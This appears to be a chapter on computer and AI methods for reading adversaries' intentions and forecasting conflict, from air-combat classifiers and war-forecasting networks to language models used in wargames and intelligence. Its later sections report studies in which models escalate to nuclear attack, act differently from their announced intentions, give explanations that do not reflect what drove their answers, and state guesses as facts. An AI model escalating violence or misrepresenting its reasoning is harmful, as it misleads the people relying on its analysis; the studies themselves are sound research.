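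Shen and How (2019), in *Active Perception in Adversarial Scenarios using Maximum Entropy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, simulated an opponent who reacts. An automated guard at a checkpoint must work out whether an approaching stranger is neutral or hostile. In each of ten rounds it uses a hand signal, a loudspeaker or a flare, and the stranger either stays put or comes closer. Neutral strangers stay put 60 per cent of the time after a hand signal, 75 per cent after the loudspeaker and 90 per cent after a flare. After each response, the guard updates its estimate of how likely the stranger is to be hostile.

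A hostile stranger can use this. Suppose the guard is 50 per cent suspicious and assumes that hostile strangers stay put after a hand signal only 20 per cent of the time. If the stranger stays put, suspicion falls to:

(0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.25

The stranger can pause to lower the guard's suspicion, then advance. Shen and How tested a stranger who paused whenever suspicion rose above a set level. The stranger could manipulate a guard that followed a fixed policy of using hand signals when suspicion was low and the loudspeaker otherwise. A guard that had learned to choose partly at random was much harder to manipulate and ended up considerably more suspicious of hostile strangers.

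The test favoured the stranger, who always knew how suspicious the guard was. A real pilot would have to guess this from the defenders' reactions. The remedy also does not transfer directly, because the guard acts to gain evidence, while the aircraft networks only label the data they receive. Adding randomness to those labels would make them worse. A defender could instead vary how it tests an aircraft, for example by changing when it sends a radio warning or an interceptor, so that the enemy cannot rehearse the responses.

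Xia, Chen and Fang (2023), in *Air Combat Intention Recognition with Incomplete Information*, warn that an enemy can use false moves to mislead networks that rely only on data. Their method forecasts a fighter's next state with a recurrent network and matches it to an intention with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests. A function based on expert experience then evaluates the target's manoeuvres and screens out attacks that may be feints. They tested the method in simulated combat between two fighters.

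This screen has the same weakness as the labels, because it recognises only the feints that the experts know about. It also adds a risk, since any supposed feint it removes from the list of attacks could be a real attack. A pilot who learned how the screen works would want to make his attack look like a clumsy feint.

### Letting the program stay uncertain

A program that must choose one label will often be wrong if an attack looks like a feint, or a bomber like an airliner. Forcing a choice also hides doubt, as the merging formula in *KGTLIR* shows. In an example from Cao and colleagues, the neural network puts 65 per cent on one intention and 35 per cent on attack, while the knowledge graph puts 13 per cent on the first and 48 per cent on attack. The formula multiplies each pair and rescales the results to add up to 100 per cent. This gives 34 per cent for the first intention and 66 per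 cent for attack, so the program reports an attack. An officer who sees only the label would not know that the two models had disagreed.

Bhutia and colleagues argue that an uncertain answer is often better for a pilot than a wrong one. Their program has joint entries for "bomber or airliner" and "military or civilian helicopter". Each joint entry receives twice the smaller of the two beliefs. If a classifier gives 0.40 to bomber and 0.30 to airliner, the joint entry gets 0.60, and bomber and airliner keep 0.06 and 0.04. If it gives 0.65 to bomber and 0.05 to airliner, the joint entry gets 0.10 and bomber still leads with 0.56. When two of the program's three classifiers disagree within a pair, the conflict also goes to the joint entry, instead of disappearing as it does in *KGTLIR*.

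With this method the program misidentified 251 one-second slices of bomber flights, down from 475 with the standard way of combining evidence. If these counts cover all 100 bomber flights in the test set, the error rate fell from about 24 to 13 per cent. Overall accuracy for aircraft type was 88 per cent. However, Bhutia and colleagues count an answer as correct if it includes the true type, so "bomber or airliner" is correct for either. This is a fair way to reward a program for reporting uncertainty, but a program that always gave that answer would never misidentify either type. The fall in errors therefore does not necessarily mean that the program became better at recognising bombers.

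The usefulness of an uncertain answer depends on how much time the crew has. If they have a minute, they can wait while the program adds more evidence each second. If they have to decide immediately, they know from the answer that they may be about to shoot down an airliner, but the decision to fire is still theirs.

The program's estimate of uncertainty also covers only the confusions its designers already knew about. For each classifier, it assigns some belief to "any type at all", but this amount is simply the classifier's error rate in testing, whatever the target. For the best of the three, that is 19 per cent. A surveillance balloon, which none of the eight types covers, would start with the same 19 per cent as an easily recognised fighter, and the program would divide the other 81 per cent among the wrong types of aircraft.

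## Neural networks that forecast war between states

The aircraft networks label what one pilot is doing over a few seconds or minutes. Political scientists have used neural networks to estimate how likely two countries are to clash in a given year. Beck, King and Zeng (2000) made the best-known case for this approach in *Improving Quantitative Studies of International Conflict*. As far as they knew, no sound statistical model using yearly data had given a conflict between states a probability above one half.

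They thought this was because most pairs of countries have almost no chance of fighting, so a change in their circumstances makes no visible difference. Swaziland's risk of war with St Lucia would stay near zero if Swaziland became slightly less democratic, while the risk of war between Iran and Iraq might fall a great deal if both became slightly more democratic. The usual methods estimate roughly the average effect across all pairs, so the many harmless pairs hide what happens in the few dangerous ones.

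### Seven facts about two countries

Beck and his co-authors used 23,529 pair-years from 1947 to 1989, where a pair-year is one pair of countries in one year. They kept only pairs of neighbours and pairs that included a major power. They tried to forecast new "militarized interstate disputes", which include threats and shows of force as well as war. Such disputes began in 976 pair-years, or 4.1 per cent.

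The models used seven facts about each pair of countries in each year: whether they were neighbours, whether they were allies, how similar their alliances were, how unequal their military power was, how democratic each of the two was, and how many years had passed since their last dispute. The standard method, logistic regression, multiplies each fact by a weight, adds the results and uses an S-shaped curve to turn the total into a probability. The neural network uses about 25 of these curves, each with its own weights, and combines their outputs with a final curve.

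The regression therefore has 8 adjustable numbers and the network about 226. The network's additional numbers let the effect of one fact depend on all the others. Among high-risk pairs of countries, for example, the network put the chance of a dispute at almost 80 per cent if the two had clashed the year before, while the regression put it below 25 per cent.

A model with 226 adjustable numbers can also memorise chance patterns in its data. To guard against this, Beck and his co-authors built in a preference for small weights and did not look at the data for 1986 to 1989 until they had finished designing the network. Those four years contained 84 disputes and 2,398 peaceful pair-years. The team counted any probability above 0.50 as a forecast of a dispute.

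The regression's forecast probability never reached 0.50, so it predicted none of the 84 disputes. The network predicted 14, or 16.7 per cent, compared with 25.3 per cent in the years used for training. It also raised false alarms in about 14 of the peaceful pair-years, so half of its 28 alarms were correct. With numbers this small, a few disputes more or less would have changed the result noticeably. The difference between the two models would not have shown up in their accuracy, because a forecast of permanent peace is right about 96 per cent of the time.

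The regression forecast no wars partly because the threshold was set at 0.50. The average risk was 4.1 per cent, so even a pair of states at ten times the average fell below it. Beck and his co-authors acknowledged that a government that fears a missed war more than a false alarm should set a lower threshold, and the regression would then forecast some wars too. They maintained that it would not come close to the neural network at any threshold.

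### The argument over the comparison

De Marchi, Gelpi and Grynaviski (2004), in *Untangling Neural Nets*, objected that the network had outperformed a weak model. They also disputed the standards used to judge the forecasts, and questioned how much a method so flexible that its weights are hard to interpret can contribute to theory. They built a fuller regression and compared it with a neural network and with linear discriminant analysis, an older method that separates two groups using a weighted sum of the variables. The neural network did not perform substantially better than either, so they preferred the traditional methods, which make hypotheses easier to test.

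Beck, King and Zeng (2004), in *Theory and Evidence in International Conflict*, replied that the network still forecast better than the regression on the same data when both were tested the same way. By their measure, the network improved on the regression's forecasts by as much as the regression improved on a model with no theoretical variables. This measure is relative, so if those variables help the regression only a little, the network's lead is also small.

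They also argued that the regression is a special case of the network, so the network would find anything the regression could. This guarantees that the network fits the training years at least as well, but the simpler model can still predict later years better because it overfits less. Their point about democracy was stronger. The critics' regression fixed the form of democracy's effect on conflict in advance, whereas the network could estimate it. In 2000 the network had found that pairs of countries were most prone to conflict when both were only moderately democratic.

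The two sides agreed that any such model should be tested partly on its forecasts for years outside the training data. They disagreed about the size of the lead, but the network missed five in every six disputes in the original test.

### Why most alarms about war would be false

Wars are much rarer than these disputes, which makes an alarm about one harder to trust. Suppose 10,000 pair-years contain 20 wars. A model catches 90 per cent of the wars and raises a false alarm in only 5 per cent of the peaceful years, which sounds excellent. It gives 18 correct alarms. But there are 9,980 peaceful pair-years, and 5 per cent of them is 499. The share of alarms that are correct is:

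18 ÷ (18 + 499) = 3.5 per cent

Catching the remaining two wars would barely help, since 20 correct alarms out of 519 is still under 4 per cent. Cutting false alarms would help much more. If the model raised false alarms in 0.5 per cent of peaceful years, there would be about 50 of them, and 26 per cent of all its alarms would be correct. For half of its alarms to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall below 0.2 per cent.

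Lagazio and Russett, in *A Neural Network Analysis of Militarized Disputes, 1885–1992*, trained a network on a more balanced mixture of disputes and non-disputes, because a network trained mostly on peaceful years learns to forecast peace. It correctly identified 82 per cent of disputes and 72 per cent of non-disputes in the Cold War. In data of this kind, about 95 per cent of observations are peaceful, so 1,000 pair-years would contain about 50 disputes. At those rates, the network would catch about 41 of them and raise about 266 false alarms.

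| Model | Share of pair-years with the event | Events caught | False alarms in peaceful pair-years | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented war model | 0.2% | 90% | 5% | 3.5% |
| Lagazio and Russett, Cold War | about 5% | 82% | 28% | about 13% |
| Beck and colleagues, 1986–89 | 3.4% | 16.7% | 0.6% | 50% |

Lagazio and Russett also applied their Cold War network to the decades before the Cold War, and its accuracy fell to nearly 65 per cent for both disputes and non-disputes. They took this as evidence that much the same causes were at work in both periods. The drop also measures distribution shift, a problem forecasters face today when they apply a network trained on past data to the future.

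An alarm that is correct 3.5 per cent of the time can still be useful. In the invented case, it raises the estimated chance of war from 0.2 per cent to 3.5 per cent, and the 9,483 pair-years without an alarm contain only two wars. An alarm is worth acting on if the probability of war, multiplied by the harm that acting would prevent, exceeds the probability of peace, multiplied by the harm of acting needlessly. Asking two analysts to study a pair of countries for a week does almost no harm, so 3.5 per cent is enough to justify it. A pre-emptive attack on the same evidence would hit a country that was not about to start a war about 96 times in 100.

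### VIEWS and its competitions

The most prominent public forecasting project is VIEWS, the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System, which the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) runs with Uppsala University. It forecasts monthly deaths in armed conflict for every country and for squares about 55 kilometres across in Africa and the Middle East. Its official forecast combines several models, and outside teams enter neural networks and other methods in its competitions. The competitions count deaths in conflicts with a government on at least one side, so they cover civil wars as well as the much rarer wars between states.

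In an earlier competition, teams forecast how the number of deaths would change. Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2025) recall in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* that a forecast of no change beat most of the models on common measures. Even very sophisticated models tended to miss the outbreak of conflict in places that had been peaceful.

For the next competition, the organisers asked for probabilities instead of single numbers. One country might have a 1 per cent chance of 120 deaths next month, and another a 60 per cent chance of two. Both forecasts average 1.2 deaths, but only the first country may be close to a war. Thirteen teams entered. Randahl and Vegelius (2024) explain in *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* that the teams submitted their forecasts by the end of June 2024 for the following twelve months, and the organisers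 stored them until the outcomes were known, so nobody could tune a model to the answers.

The main score, the continuous ranked probability score, compares the whole forecast with the outcome, and lower is better. For a forecast of a single number, it equals the size of the error in deaths. Hegre and colleagues give the example of a forecast with a 90 per cent chance of no deaths and a 10 per cent chance of 101. It scores 0.1² × 101 = 1.01 if nobody dies and 0.9² × 101 = 81.81 if 101 people die.

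A forecast of certain peace would score 0 in a peaceful month and 101 in a month with 101 deaths. The 10 per cent warning scores about one point worse in a peaceful month and about 19 points better in a violent one, so it improves the average score only if violence comes in more than one month in twenty. For smaller risks, even a good warning barely improves the score. If the real chance of 101 deaths is 1 in 100, a forecaster who gives exactly that figure improves the expected score by only 1 per cent over a forecast of certain peace.

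Simple forecasts are hard to beat because 87 per cent of country-months have no deaths. The table shows the scores that three simple country forecasts would have had. Each used data up to October to forecast the whole next calendar year.

| Forecast | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deaths anywhere | 24.1 | 23.0 | 32.0 | 87.3 | 121.0 | 53.5 | 56.8 |
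| Every month like last October | 20.2 | 9.5 | 23.7 | 85.6 | 131.0 | 679.0 | 158.2 |
| Spread of the past 12 months | 14.5 | 9.2 | 21.3 | 76.9 | 124.0 | 50.4 | 49.4 |

The no-change forecast did well while existing wars continued but became much less accurate in 2023. This was probably because of Ethiopia, where the fighting was extremely deadly in October 2022 and a truce followed in November. The forecast repeated October's death toll for every month of 2023. Basing the forecast on the past twelve months instead of one reduces such errors. But in 2022, when Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, even the twelve-month forecast did slightly worse than a forecast of no deaths anywhere.

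According to PRIO, the simple forecast based on the past twelve months, which the organisers call Conflictology, was ahead of every team's entry in the 2023/24 competition as of February 2025, both for countries and for the smaller squares. Randahl and Vegelius's model, which assigns each country to a state of conflict and estimates its chances of moving to another, was close behind at country level.

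Conflictology cannot warn of a new war. If a country has had no conflict deaths for twelve months, all the values it draws on are zero, so it forecasts peace with complete certainty. It still led the competition, because most months resemble the year before them and large continuing wars dominate the average score. A government that chose its warning system from that ranking would get good estimates of deaths in existing wars but no warning of new ones.

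### Newer networks and the pull of the past

Some recent networks beat the simple forecasts, at least on certain questions. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (von der Maase, 2025) presents HydraNet, which treats each month as a picture of Africa and the Middle East. Each pixel's value is the number of deaths in one square of the map. The network learns how the pictures change and predicts the next ones, up to 36 months ahead, without any other data.

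In a test on data from 2016 to 2018, HydraNet and VIEWS both clearly beat a no-change forecast on most measures. The partial exception was the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and what happened. The no-change forecast probably does well on it because nearly all squares stay peaceful. HydraNet also beat VIEWS on average precision, which is higher when the squares that turn violent are near the top of a model's list of risks. Ranking squares by risk is easier than forecasting how many people will die, and it is useful to an aid agency deciding where to send staff.

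*Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (Iacus, Qi and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that forecasts conflict deaths and estimates the chance that a country will have at least 25 in a month. From August 2024 to July 2025, it forecast deaths more accurately than the official VIEWS forecast and several other statistical and neural models, at every range from one to twelve months ahead. The comparison did not include Conflictology, a stronger model that had been leading the VIEWS competition over most of the same months.

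Iacus and colleagues found that their forecasts depended most on recent violence in the same place and in neighbouring places. Slow-changing conditions, the kind that Beck and colleagues relied on, added little over a few months. Climate stress mattered in some regions, either as the main driver or by making existing conflict worse.

This reliance on the recent past can be seen on a map. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) compares forecasts for the border between Kenya and Somalia in the first half of 2023. The VIEWS forecast looks like a blurred copy of the previous year's deaths. It predicted more than seven deaths in 19 squares, but only 7 squares had that many. A rival model, ShapeFinder, predicted more than seven deaths in 8 squares. This is one example from a paper that favours ShapeFinder, and the close total does not show that ShapeFinder picked the right squares. But one would expect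 this blurring from any model whose best evidence is where people died last year.

### Risk and intention

All these models estimate risk from circumstances. Beck and his co-authors describe 1,000 pairs of countries, each with a 10 per cent chance of war. If the model is well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often the events occur, about 100 of those pairs should go to war, but the model cannot identify which ones. It has no information about whether a government in any pair plans to attack. Two pairs with the same seven facts receive the same probability, even if a government in one pair signed an attack order in June, because the order changes none of that year's figures.

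A border patrol can open fire without orders and start a dispute that neither government planned or wanted. A correct forecast of a dispute is therefore weak evidence that a model has detected anyone's intention.

Von der Maase argues that past deaths may stand in for things nobody measures well, such as shifting strategic incentives or the breakdown of a ceasefire. If so, a network trained on deaths detects some traces of leaders' decisions, but only after people have started dying. The record is empty before the first attack, which helps explain why these models so often miss new outbreaks. A network given only monthly death counts also has no access to news of a mobilisation, which a human forecaster or a language model can read.

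The KGB's model of national power also started from circumstances, and its designers jumped to the conclusion that the United States intended to attack. The academic models estimate only the risk of war, and their estimates can be checked against thousands of past cases. A person can then combine that risk with evidence about intention, which the fuzzy programs for air defence could not do because they lacked base rates.

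In the invented example of the brigade that has left its barracks, the report of ammunition moving forward is nine times as likely if the brigade is preparing to attack as it would be if the brigade were on exercise. If the brigade belongs to one of two quiet neighbours whose history puts the odds of attack against exercise at 1 to 99, the report raises the odds to 9 to 99, which is about an 8 per cent probability of attack. If the two countries fought last year and the odds start at 1 to 4, the same report raises them to 9 to 4, or 69 per cent. The analyst must not count the same evidence twice, for instance by taking the starting odds from a forecast that already includes the troop movements.

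A reviewer can correct an input, such as an out-of-date alliance, but reviewing the forecast itself is harder. No single outcome can show that a 10 per cent forecast was wrong. That takes a long record of forecasts and outcomes, and very few wars may occur while a war-warning office is operating.

It is unclear how much governments rely on such forecasts. According to PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026), a report on one of the VIEWS project's grants, the British, German and Canadian governments use VIEWS for internal planning, but the politics are sensitive and they rarely tell the researchers how. Canada's defence department and armed forces are also running their own competition, in which teams must supply machine-generated explanations with their forecasts of deaths.

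The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization has the clearest plan for acting on VIEWS forecasts without a case-by-case decision. It is working with PRIO on a way to feed them automatically into decisions about releasing money before a food crisis. A false alarm there would waste money on food aid for a place that did not need it, but would give no neighbouring army a reason to mobilise.

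## Large language models as analysts and simulated adversaries

A large language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing, and then to follow instructions and answer questions. It can read news reports, which war-forecasting networks do not receive. Armed forces and intelligence services now use these models for parts of an analyst's job. Researchers have tested how the models behave in simulated crises and, more recently, how well they forecast real ones.

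### Demonstrations and documented use

The American software company Palantir sells a platform that connects language models to military data. NDTV, citing the magazine Wired, describes a demonstration in which the system alerts an analyst to unusual enemy activity in radar or satellite imagery, and the analyst asks a chatbot which unit may be there. The chatbot, which can run on Anthropic's Claude, suggests an armoured battalion based on the pattern of equipment. The analyst can send a drone for more pictures and then ask for "courses of action", which include an airstrike and long-range artillery.

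The demonstration goes from identifying the battalion to choosing a response. It skips the harder step that the Army's 1995 handout stressed, working out what the unit intends to do. Palantir also chose the scenario for this sales presentation, so it can't show how often the chatbot names the wrong unit. The company has presented the platform this way since its April 2023 launch video, which Straight Arrow News covered in *New AI platform can create military battle plans using classified networks*.

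The military's real use of these tools is better documented for targeting than for analysis. Palantir also built the Maven Smart System, which American forces use to find and select targets. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that US Central Command's system drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and that image-recognition models mark possible targets in live video with a yellow box. According to OODA Loop's *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to U.S. campaign in Iran*, the military used Maven and Claude to strike 1,000 targets, about one every 86 seconds, in the first 24 hours of its attack on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026.

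Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon had confirmed Claude's key part in preparing the attack, although the Pentagon and Anthropic were by then in a dispute over limits on military use. A week later, Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon used the model mainly through Palantir. These accounts concern finding targets and preparing strikes, a different task from judging what Iran's leaders intended.

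The CIA is closer to using language models to judge an enemy's intentions. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reports that Michael Ellis, the agency's deputy director, said it had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) adds that no human took part in writing it. The report's subject and accuracy are not public. Ellis also promised analysts AI "coworkers" that would help to draft key judgements but would not "do the thinking". The distinction is thin because key judgements are an intelligence report's conclusions, so an analyst who starts from an AI draft of them sees a machine-generated assessment of the enemy before forming their own.

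Adoption was still speeding up in the second half of 2026. In July, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quoted the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, as saying that the agency could not wait for a risk-free approach. In September, *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026) described similar changes at the CIA, the National Security Agency and the Pentagon's own intelligence agency. Officials have said much more about the number and speed of their tools than about how often the tools read an adversary correctly.

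### Chatbots that play foreign leaders

The CIA has also built a chatbot that lets analysts question virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers. According to The Star's *CIA's chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025), a reprinted New York Times report, the agency's analysts have long compiled profiles of leaders from spies' reports and public information to predict their behaviour, and the chatbot helps with that work. The agency's technology chief praised how cheaply and quickly his team had deployed it. The report gives no figure for how often a virtual leader's answer matched what the real one did.

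Such a tool is useful only if the virtual leader answers as the real leader would. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, tested something close to this. They asked 214 national-security experts, in 48 teams, to advise an American president during a fictional crisis with China in the Taiwan Strait. In the first move, the teams set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, the weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and the teams planned a response. The researchers then had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o play the same game, with one model simulating all six members of a team, and ran 80 games for each set-up.

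Of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 matched the experts on 10 and GPT-4o on 9, so the newer models did not imitate the experts better. When the researchers described every member of a simulated team as a "strict pacifist", or every member as an "aggressive sociopath", none of the three models' choices changed to a statistically significant degree in either move.

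If a model plays a pacifist and a sociopath the same way, its portrayal of a foreign president may mostly reflect the model's default behavior. But the finding that models do this comes from old models given one-line descriptions of imaginary people, and the CIA can give its chatbot long profiles of real ones. An analyst could check for the problem by asking virtual versions of two very different leaders the same question and comparing their answers.

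A language model that imitated a leader more convincingly would still have incomplete information. It learns about a leader mainly from published text, and leaders publish what they want others to read. A simulation of Andropov built from his public speeches, for example, would have included nothing about the search for signs of a nuclear attack, which he announced to the KGB in secret. The CIA could add secret reports to the profile, but if it had a spy who knew the leader's plans, it would have little need for the simulation.

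### Models as heads of government

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, created eight imaginary nations, each with its own history and goals. In each run, copies of one model governed all eight for 14 simulated days. Each day a nation could choose from 27 actions, from trade talks to nuclear attack, and a separate model described the consequences. The researchers ran each of five models ten times in each of three scenarios.

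The researchers scored actions by severity: −2 for de-escalation, 0 for carrying on as before, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for nuclear use. In the neutral scenario, which began without any prior attack, GPT-3.5's average daily score per nation rose from about 10 to 26. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons in any scenario. In the neutral scenario, GPT-3.5 took 1.2 nuclear actions per run, and a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training took about 20. Scores could jump by more than half in a day, and the researchers found no pattern that would let them predict the jumps.

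In one run, GPT-3.5, governing a nation called Red, wrote that Purple's new nuclear weapons threatened Red's security and regional influence, and ordered a full nuclear attack on Purple. The KGB's model of national power also inferred danger from capability. Rivera and colleagues suggest that models may have picked up a bias towards escalation from scholarly writing on international relations, which covers how conflicts escalate more than how they de-escalate. They did not test this idea, and they call their experiment a proof of concept.

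### Predicting the opponent's next move

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) is the study that comes closest to measuring how models assess an enemy. Payne set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against each other, and against copies of themselves, in 21 simulated nuclear crises lasting 329 turns in all. On each turn, a model assessed its opponent, forecast the opponent's next action, announced its own intention, and then chose an action that could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender (−95 points) to strategic nuclear war (1,000 points), but the models saw only the descriptions, not the points.

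| Model | Average forecasting error | Forecasts within 50 points | Forecasts at least 200 points too low | Games in which it used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 points | 66% | 6% | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 points | 59% | 11% | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 points | 51% | 8% | 79% |

Payne treats a forecast within 50 points as exact, which is lenient at the bottom of the ladder and strict at the top. A forecast of formal diplomatic protests (3 points) would count as exact if the opponent sent troops on cross-border raids (50), as would a forecast of a full-scale conventional assault (80) if the opponent announced that it was considering nuclear weapons (125). But a forecast of a nuclear threat against cities (850) would be wrong if the opponent issued a final nuclear warning (950).

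A simple baseline for these percentages is to believe every announcement. The models did what they had announced, to within 50 points, about 70 per cent of the time, so this rule would have matched or beaten the best model's forecasts. The comparison is a little unfair, because the models had to forecast before they saw the announcement.

Some of the largest forecasting errors came when a deadline was close. In one game, GPT-5.2 had often threatened more than it carried out. On the 19th of 20 turns, Gemini forecast that it would choose all-out conventional war, but GPT-5.2 chose a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes, which scored 625 points higher. The game's accident rule, which sometimes makes an action more severe than the player chose, then turned the strikes into full strategic war. Gemini had extrapolated from 18 turns of behaviour, as a warning analyst might after years of exercises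 that ended peacefully.

In the 21 games, no model chose any of the eight options for conceding or withdrawing. An analyst who used these models to play an adversary would conclude that the adversary never backs down, although Khrushchev did in 1962. Payne's scenarios encouraged this refusal to concede. In one, the players read a warning that the side that struck first would probably survive and the side that hesitated faced annihilation.

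### Playing a war and reading one

Researchers usually score a wargame player on how aggressive its decisions are, but an analyst has to estimate what the other side will do, and those estimates can be checked against events. In Payne's games, a less aggressive player was not necessarily a better forecaster. Claude used nuclear weapons in more games than the other two models and was also the best forecaster. GPT-5.2 was the most restrained player when there was no deadline, but it tended to expect too much restraint from its opponents. An intelligence service that picked the most restrained model might get one that underrates threats.

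GPT-3.5's escalation therefore does not show that it would misread the brigade that left its barracks. A wargame briefing is also short and mostly true, while an analyst's file contains mistakes, gaps and perhaps planted reports. The models in Payne's experiment played against other language models, which may have been easier or harder to predict than a human government. These experiments are more relevant to the later step in Palantir's demonstrations, where the chatbot proposes a response, because a tendency to escalate could affect the options a commander sees.

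### Eleven moments in the Iran war

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, tested models on a real crisis that began after the models' training had ended. They picked 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March 2026 and wrote 42 questions about what would happen next. For each moment, they gave the models earlier news articles from a collection covering 12 outlets and asked for an analysis and a probability.

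On 27 February, the day before the attack, the models generally argued that the American build-up had gone too far for Washington to withdraw without losing credibility, which was good reasoning about intention. Asked next whether the United States might put sanctions or diplomacy ahead of military action, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash gave more weight than before to reports of progress in the Geneva talks. GPT-5.4 wrote that Trump "appears to want leverage, not necessarily war for its own sake". Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave diplomacy a much lower probability, consistent with its first answer and with the attack the next day.

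The two questions asked about the same situation from opposite directions, and two of the models leaned each time toward the answer the wording suggested. The researchers asked every question separately, so a model answering the second could not see its answer to the first. An analyst can catch this bias by asking for the chance of war and the chance of no war in separate sessions and checking that they add up to about 100 per cent. The episode also shows how an enemy could mislead a model that reads the news. A government planning to attack could keep talks going and let the mediators report progress.

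A day later, the models predicted that Iran would aim at military targets. GPT-5.4 based this on Iran's habit of "calibrated, politically framed retaliation". The models were asked only whether Iran would bomb American and Israeli territory indiscriminately instead of hitting American bases, and their answer may have been right. But the researchers' list of events for the next week includes attacks on an oil refinery and a tanker, and an Iranian apology to neighbouring countries. Iran's past restraint, which much published analysis emphasises, was probably a poor guide to how far the war would spread.

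Li and colleagues found the models more reliable on economic and logistical questions than on ambiguous political ones involving many parties, and most questions about intentions are of the second kind. Their test also favours the models, because people who already knew how the first week had gone helped to choose the questions. Asking whether Gulf states could become targets, for example, is a hint that they did. The result comes from one crisis, and the researchers allowed as little as a week for an event to happen before counting the answer as no.

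### Invented facts and unreliable reasons

A language model generates text that is likely given what it has read, but likely text can be false. In the barracks case, it might add that the brigade has drawn ammunition, because brigades in stories about invasions usually have. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), published in the CIA's journal, warns that generative models produce many "convincing-but-wrong hypotheses". Wargames hardly test for this, because the player's briefing contains all the facts of the game and there are no outside facts to check.

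In the Iran study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 discussed the appointment of Mojtaba Khamenei as supreme leader in an answer for 28 February, but the study's timeline puts his appointment on 3 March. The model may have treated a likely successor as the actual one, in which case it would have stated a guess as fact and the guess came true. Or later news may have got into its file, for example through an article that an outlet updated after the date on it, which would have made the test easier than it looked. A reviewer could settle the matter only by finding the article behind the sentence.

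Asking a language model for its reasons helps less than asking an expert system, which displays the rules that produced its conclusion. A language model's explanation is more generated text, and it may not describe what produced the answer. Before one of the strikes in Payne's games, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's habit of crying wolf might hide a real attack, but it still forecast only a nuclear threat. A reviewer who read the explanation would have thought the forecast accounted for that danger.

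Lamparth and colleagues tested whether the model invented its reasons by varying how much discussion it wrote before announcing a team's decision. If the decision were already settled, the length of the discussion should not matter. Longer discussions generally led to more aggressive choices, so the text had some influence on the decision. But the imaginary players rarely disagreed, and mostly stated a preference and endorsed what others had said, which the researchers call "farcical harmony". A person reading the transcript would find little in the arguments to explain why longer discussions led to more aggressive choices.

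### What a fast reader can add

The best argument for using language models as analysts is the amount they can read. By the last moment in the Iran study, the collection held 1,787 articles with about 889,000 words. A person reading 240 words a minute would need about 62 hours to read it, and the situation would have changed by then. A model can also ask the same question of every article and work overnight. Models ease the shortage of experts that Lenat and his colleagues hoped to relieve, and nobody has to write their rules.

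Even so, the models in the study did not receive every article, because the researchers limited the input to 480,000 characters and dropped the oldest articles first. Each article could take up to 2,000 characters of text, so there was room for fewer than 240 articles of that length. In a warning problem the oldest reports can matter most, because an army that left its barracks three weeks ago may have made no news since.

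Training a language model on a large amount of text does not help if the text covers conflicts unevenly. Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, compared English-language news coverage of 22 countries with the number of violent events and protests in each. Israel had about 64 articles per event and Myanmar had 0.29. She asked Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o, two models from 2024, to forecast whether deaths in a country would rise at least 30 per cent above their recent level in the next 30 days. The test had 660 cases, and deaths rose that much in 132 of them.

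Llama forecast a rise in all 210 cases from the seven least-covered countries. GPT-4o forecast none in the 120 cases from the four most-covered ones, so it missed all five real escalations there, including Israel's in October 2023. Each model in effect classed these countries as violent or stable, regardless of the month. On F1, which combines precision and recall, Llama scored 0.374 and GPT-4o 0.333. Forecasting a rise every time would also have scored 0.333.

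A simple regression scored 0.402, but the comparison was unequal because the regression had figures for recent deaths, while the models had only the country's name and the dates. Nemkova's second test is more informative. She gave the models the number of violent events in each of the previous three months, and their scores fell to 0.252 and 0.168. They still had less information than the regression, but extra evidence should not make a forecaster worse. The test used models from 2024 that could not search for news.

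### The gains in forecasting

Systems that can search are much better. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the main public comparison, ForecastBench. According to Epoch AI, a research group, models in ForecastBench must give probabilities for events that have not happened yet, so they cannot have read the answers. Some questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and others come from databases of share prices, economic statistics and armed conflict.

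The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* compares models with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The best model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for the superforecasters. Lower is better, and always answering 50 per cent would score 0.25. Models were improving by about 0.016 a year, so the institute expected them to match the superforecasters in late 2026.

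In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had probably drawn level with superforecasters, slightly earlier than projected. One of them, Cassi, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news on each, discards what is old or irrelevant, and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then reads their reasoning and produces the final forecast. This is closer to how a careful analyst works than asking a chatbot a single question.

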